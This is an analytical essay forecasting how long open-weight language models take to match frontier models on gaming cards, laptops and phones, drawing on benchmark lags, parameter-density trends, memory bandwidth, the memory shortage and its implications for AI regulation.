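Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that the lag for gaming cards has stayed near the top of the 2025 range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that fits on an RTX 5090. Its hosted version scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag was about ten months. The margin of error on Qwen's score is wide enough that the lag could be anywhere from about three months to more than a year.

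In September 2026, the best model that runs on one GPU was 23 points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that runs on one server was 10 points below, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). These gaps can be converted to months only roughly. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the frontier reached 51 points in March 2026 with GPT-5.4, and Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June. A one-GPU model 23 points below that, at about 37, was therefore at least six months behind in September, and about eleven if the frontier had climbed at the same pace before March. The "one GPU" may be a data-centre card with more memory than any gaming card has.

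### Open-weight models of any size

Every model that a consumer can download is an open-weight model, so the open-weight lag sets a minimum for the consumer lag. Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at three months on average between January 2023 and October 2025. For January to May 2026, the figure was four months.

The May estimate matches the best open-weight model available on each day of the period with the most recent frontier model that was not significantly better. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in only 5% of resampled data sets. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the frontier model's, the lag is six months. Epoch AI says even that may be too short, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and companies do not always release their strongest models.

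Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

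| Measure | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, capabilities index | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Mozilla, METR task length | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, progress index | December 2026 | 3 months |

The cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and the furniture figure from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Lags seem to be longer on specialised skills than on general indexes.

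*How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Tuning models to public tests would produce this kind of difference. The result suggests that any lag measured on public benchmarks, including the lags for gaming cards, is about four months too short.

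The measured history of the open-weight lag can also depend on the choice of test. On yaroslavvb's chart, the lag was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 matched a model that was 9.8 months old. SemiAnalysis uses a different set of tests for each period, because a fixed set becomes too easy or starts out too hard. On its tests, DeepSeek-V3 roughly equalled GPT-4o, which was seven months old.

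### Counting the halvings

The densing law gives a separate forecast. Suppose the model to match has 1.6 trillion parameters, between Ergo's 1.1 trillion and the 2.8 trillion that investor Tunguz gives for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Matching its ability with 40 billion parameters requires a 40-fold reduction, or 5.3 halvings. At 3.5 months per halving, that would take about 19 months.

If an experience curve holds and cumulative effort grows at half its recent rate, each halving takes seven months and the shrinking takes about 37 months. The table applies both assumptions to a model released in December 2026. It uses limits of 8 billion parameters for a laptop and 4 billion for a phone. Developers of closed models don't publish their sizes, so the 10-trillion row is based on forum commenters' guess about the size of the largest one.

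| Model to match | Device | Halvings | Time trend | Experience curve, growth of cumulative effort halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 trillion | Gaming card | 5.3 | 19 months (mid-2028) | 37 months (early 2030) |
| 2.8 trillion | Gaming card | 6.1 | 21 months (autumn 2028) | 43 months (mid-2030) |
| 10 trillion | Gaming card | 8.0 | 28 months (spring 2029) | 56 months (mid-2031) |
| 1.6 trillion | Laptop | 7.6 | 27 months (early 2029) | 54 months (mid-2031) |
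| 1.6 trillion | Phone | 8.6 | 30 months (mid-2029) | 61 months (end of 2031) |

The last column is an extreme case, because cumulative effort responds slowly to a cut. If effort is measured by frontier training compute, and growth in that compute dropped from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year (half the old rate on a logarithmic scale), the shrinking in the first row would take about 28 months. If research agents instead made cumulative effort grow 50% faster, it would take about 12 months.

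### Why observed lags are shorter

Nineteen months is much longer than the 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI measured, probably mainly because the calculation starts from the frontier model's own parameter count. The densing law tracks the densest model at each date, and frontier models are rarely the densest, as with Llama-3.1-405B in 2024. If a frontier model with 1.6 trillion parameters has a quarter of the record density, a model at the record density needs only 400 billion to match it. Going from 400 billion to 40 billion takes 3.3 halvings, or about 12 months.

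GPT-4 seems to have been a case of this kind. Epoch AI lists it at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure that OpenAI has not published. In June 2024 Google's Gemma 2 27B scored 36% on GPQA Diamond, against 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and was slightly ahead of it on LM Arena. If the parameter count is right, the size needed for this level of performance halved six times, once every 2 to 2.5 months, depending on whether we count from that version or from GPT-4's debut in March 2023.

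Developers also train small models heavily. Epoch AI's survey of open-weight models reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models have used about 20 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla study recommended. This much training makes sense for a company that expects to run a model for years or wants other people to be able to run it. Distillation from larger models also helps small ones.

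Better graphics cards explain little of the difference. The move from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 raised Epoch AI's size limit from 28 billion to 40 billion parameters, a factor of about 1.4, which densing matches in less than two months.

Models on consumer hardware catch up with the frontier partly through tuning to benchmarks, and users won't see that part of the gain in their own work. The lag measured in 2026 was ten or eleven months, and adding four months for tuning makes it 14 or 15. A model running on a gaming card should therefore match the public test scores of December 2026's best models in late 2027, and their performance on unfamiliar problems in the first half of 2028. This forecast assumes that the record for capability density keeps rising at its recent pace and that frontier models do not suddenly become much larger.

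### Precision, speed and reasoning tokens

A model that fits on a device may still be too slow to use. Because the device reads every active parameter for each token, the number of tokens it generates per second cannot exceed its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the active weights. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second, a good laptop about 120 and a recent phone about 70. The table shows the maximum speeds at 4 bits per parameter; real speeds are lower.

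| Device | Model | Active weights | Highest speed, tokens per second | Time for 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 17 GB | 104 | 3 minutes |
| Laptop | EXAONE 4.0 32B | 17 GB | 7 | 48 minutes |
| Laptop | DeepSeek's 8B reasoning model | 4.4 GB | 27 | 12 minutes |
| Laptop | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 1.8 GB | 67 | 5 minutes |
| Phone | Hunyuan 4B | 2.3 GB | 31 | 11 minutes |

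On a phone, long reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for a larger model, since few users would wait 11 minutes for each answer or accept the battery drain.

Mixture-of-experts models suit laptops well. Qwen3 30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses roughly 3 billion for each token, so it runs fast on a machine with plenty of memory, even if that memory is slow. In July 2025 it scored 53 on the composite index, one point above o1. Epoch AI's method puts such models at a disadvantage because it counts all their parameters against the graphics card's memory and doesn't account for their speed.

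Stronger quantisation would also help models fit in memory. Storing each parameter in 2 bits instead of 4 would allow almost twice as many parameters, which is equivalent to one halving. Epoch AI notes that extreme quantisation usually lowers output quality. Factual recall should suffer most, because models may already store 2 to 4 bits of facts per parameter.

### The memory shortage

It is a bad time for consumers to buy memory because AI data centres have taken much of the world's supply, and the market researcher IDC expects the effects to last for years. The Chinese technology outlet 快科技, in *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026), reports from IDC's December forecast that long-term supply agreements and committed AI orders tie up about half of available capacity, and that the average smartphone price will rise 28.7% in 2026 and 16.5% in 2027. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next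 phone could be up to 30% more*, puts the 2027 average at $682. Together, these increases imply an average of about $455 in 2025.

| IDC's December 2026 forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million | 982 million |
| Change from previous year | | −14.0% | −12.6% | +3.1% |
| Average price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 | |
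| Phones under $200 | 533 million | | 180 million | |

Part of the rise in the average phone price comes from the shrinking share of cheap phones, so a buyer who always pays $600 will not see the full increase. The shortage also affects computers. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC expects PC shipments to fall another 11.2% in 2027 and sees no relief until late 2028.

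IDC's forecasts have changed considerably within a few months, and the direction of the smartphone market is much more certain than the numbers. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a steeper fall for the year than the 14% IDC forecast in December. In between, IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported the worst quarterly fall on record. The forecast for cheap phones in 2027 dropped from 285 million to 180 million.

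The shortage should do little to delay when a strong model first fits on a good device. The last upgrade in gaming-card memory was equivalent to less than two months of densing, so skipping the next one would cause a similar delay. Even if phone makers halved a phone's memory, a strong model would reach that phone only one halving period, or 3.5 months, later.

The shortage has a much larger effect on how many people own a suitable device. Someone who keeps an old phone for two more years, or who can no longer find a phone for under $200, won't get on-device AI until they next upgrade, however fast capability density rises. Epoch AI defines the consumer lag by the best hardware a consumer can buy, and the shortage widens the gap between that hardware and what most people have.

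The AI spending that takes memory away from phones also pays for the research that makes models smaller. If an experience curve holds, a fall in AI investment would slow densing and free up memory at the same time. Relief for buyers might come late, though, since Hunt reports that analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI cools off.

### Abilities that should arrive late

Broad factual recall should take longest, because the number of parameters it needs has barely fallen. If that number halves every 33 months, the central estimate from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, fitting a 1.6-trillion-parameter model's recall into 40 billion parameters will take almost 15 years. If it halves every 13 months, the fastest rate the data allow, it will take almost six. Memory matters much more for recall than for skills. Missing one upgrade of gaming cards delays progress on skills by about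 two months and on recall by about 17.

Search tools change this more than any likely improvement in models. A model that can look up the year a museum opened does not need to store it. The search results still take up memory, because they go into the cache. On Epoch AI's assumptions, 10,000 tokens of results take up about 8 gibibytes, the same space as 16 billion parameters. The largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 then drops from 40 billion parameters to about 24 billion, which sets skills back by less than three months. That delay is much shorter than the wait of six to fifteen years that search avoids.

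Search only partly replaces stored knowledge. It requires an internet connection or a large local library, and the model must detect gaps in its stored knowledge. A model without the background to recognise which facts bear on a question may never search for them. Tests that allow search and tests that forbid it will therefore give very different arrival dates for the same device.

Long agent tasks should also reach consumer hardware late, mainly because an agent that works for hours reads files, runs programs and keeps the results in its context. On the same assumptions, a cache for 128,000 tokens takes about 106 gibibytes, more than three times the memory of an RTX 5090. Newer designs compress the cache, and agents can summarise their notes and discard the rest, but a summary may omit something the agent needs later.

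When size is not restricted, open-weight models are not far behind closed models in the length of tasks they can handle. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which together imply that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long. The gap is much wider on very long texts. In a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%. A consumer model shares this weakness and has far less memory to work with.

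### Forecasts that extrapolate a closing gap

Some published forecasts treat the lag as having its own trend and extrapolate it. *Prediction*, Dborin's June 2026 post for the AI company Doubleword, did this for the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis index and forecast that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The two used different Artificial Analysis indexes, but the forecast still missed by a wide margin. Dborin had good reason to doubt it at the time, since the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed near five months.

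Extrapolating Epoch AI's trends until they cross would also be a mistake. Small open models gained 125 points a year on LM Arena, while the frontier gained 80. The small models lag by 12.4 months, or about 83 points at the frontier's pace, so they would catch up in mid-2027. After that, a model on a gaming card would beat every model in a data centre. That could not last, because a company could use the small model's recipe to train a larger one. Mozilla's doubling times of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones imply a similar crossing within a year. The closed figure is already out of date, since METR's November estimate of the frontier's doubling time is 3.6 months.

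Forecasts that give a year for frontier models on home hardware are more defensible, but they mean little unless they specify the model, the device and the ability. If the densing rate holds, 2029 is about right for a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a laptop or phone, or for a 10-trillion-parameter model on a gaming card. For the smaller model on a gaming card, 2029 would be late unless the halving time slowed to between five and seven months, which an experience curve allows if effort grows more slowly. For unaided factual recall, 2029 is far too early.

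### What developers can plan on

A company that sells access to a frontier model can expect a downloadable model to rival it, at least on public tests, within three to six months. The company's advantage then has to come from something competitors cannot copy quickly, such as reliability over long tasks or the ability to search a customer's own records.

User feedback may be another such advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed companies may be able to train on it continuously, and expects open models to spread mostly in repetitive automation. If continuous training works well, serving more tokens would directly improve the model, which is learning by doing in Wright's original sense. The companies with the most users would then improve fastest, and the open-weight lag could grow even if total effort stayed on trend. Unlike a time trend, an experience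 curve based on each company's own tokens would predict this.

Developers of phone and laptop applications can plan around a model's skills with more confidence than around its knowledge. An application that summarises, translates or edits the user's own documents needs few rare facts and only short contexts, so its capability should follow the forecasts above. An application that answers open questions should include search from the start. Developers also need to know which devices their users own, because the memory shortage will make sales of new phones a less reliable guide than usual to the phones people have.

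### Rules that restrict the strongest models

Restricting access to a frontier model usually delays the spread of its abilities only until open-weight models catch up. A group with money can then rent a server to run one, without waiting for a version that fits on a gaming card. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected users because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that an open-weight model with similar abilities had arrived about five months later. Barry found a similar lag of six to seven months across a range of tests.

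Defenders can use that five-month delay to repair many of the flaws a restricted model finds, but it is probably too short to replace old systems that nobody maintains. Repairs also need to reach users quickly. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet shipped, into working attacks.

The consumer lag matters for a different kind of control, the kind a host has over how its model or servers are used. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, keep records and close accounts, and so can a cloud provider that notices misuse on rented servers. Neither can do this when the model runs on someone's own computer. By the estimates above, frontier capability reaches gaming cards one to two years after it first appears and phones probably later, though a narrow skill that compresses well could arrive within months.

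Rules based on training compute become outdated quickly for the same reasons. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and 5.5 × 10²³ to train gpt-oss-20b. The newer model fits on a gaming graphics card and scored twice as high as GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, but a rule that applied only above 10²⁵ FLOP would cover GPT-4 and miss gpt-oss-20b. Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with progress but would cover more small developers each time. A threshold based on tested abilities avoids this, although developers and regulators then have to agree on the tests.

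Banning open weights would close the route to consumer hardware more directly. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. An American ban would have had limited reach, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, and seven of the ten most-used models by tokens on OpenRouter in August were Chinese open-weight models. It would have stopped Amazon from releasing Ergo, which was about three months behind the Chinese leader.

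How long a restriction will delay access depends partly on whether progress depends on time or on cumulative effort. If it depends on effort, a slump in AI spending would lengthen the wait before a 1.6-trillion-parameter model's abilities fit on a gaming card to between 28 and 37 months, on the figures above. If it depends on time, the wait stays at 19 months or less, whatever happens to spending. A government setting a deadline for securing hospitals or power grids cannot yet know which is right, and overestimating the time available would do more harm than underestimating it. It should therefore plan on the open-weight lag of about half a year for well-funded attackers, and on about a year for anyone with a gaming computer.
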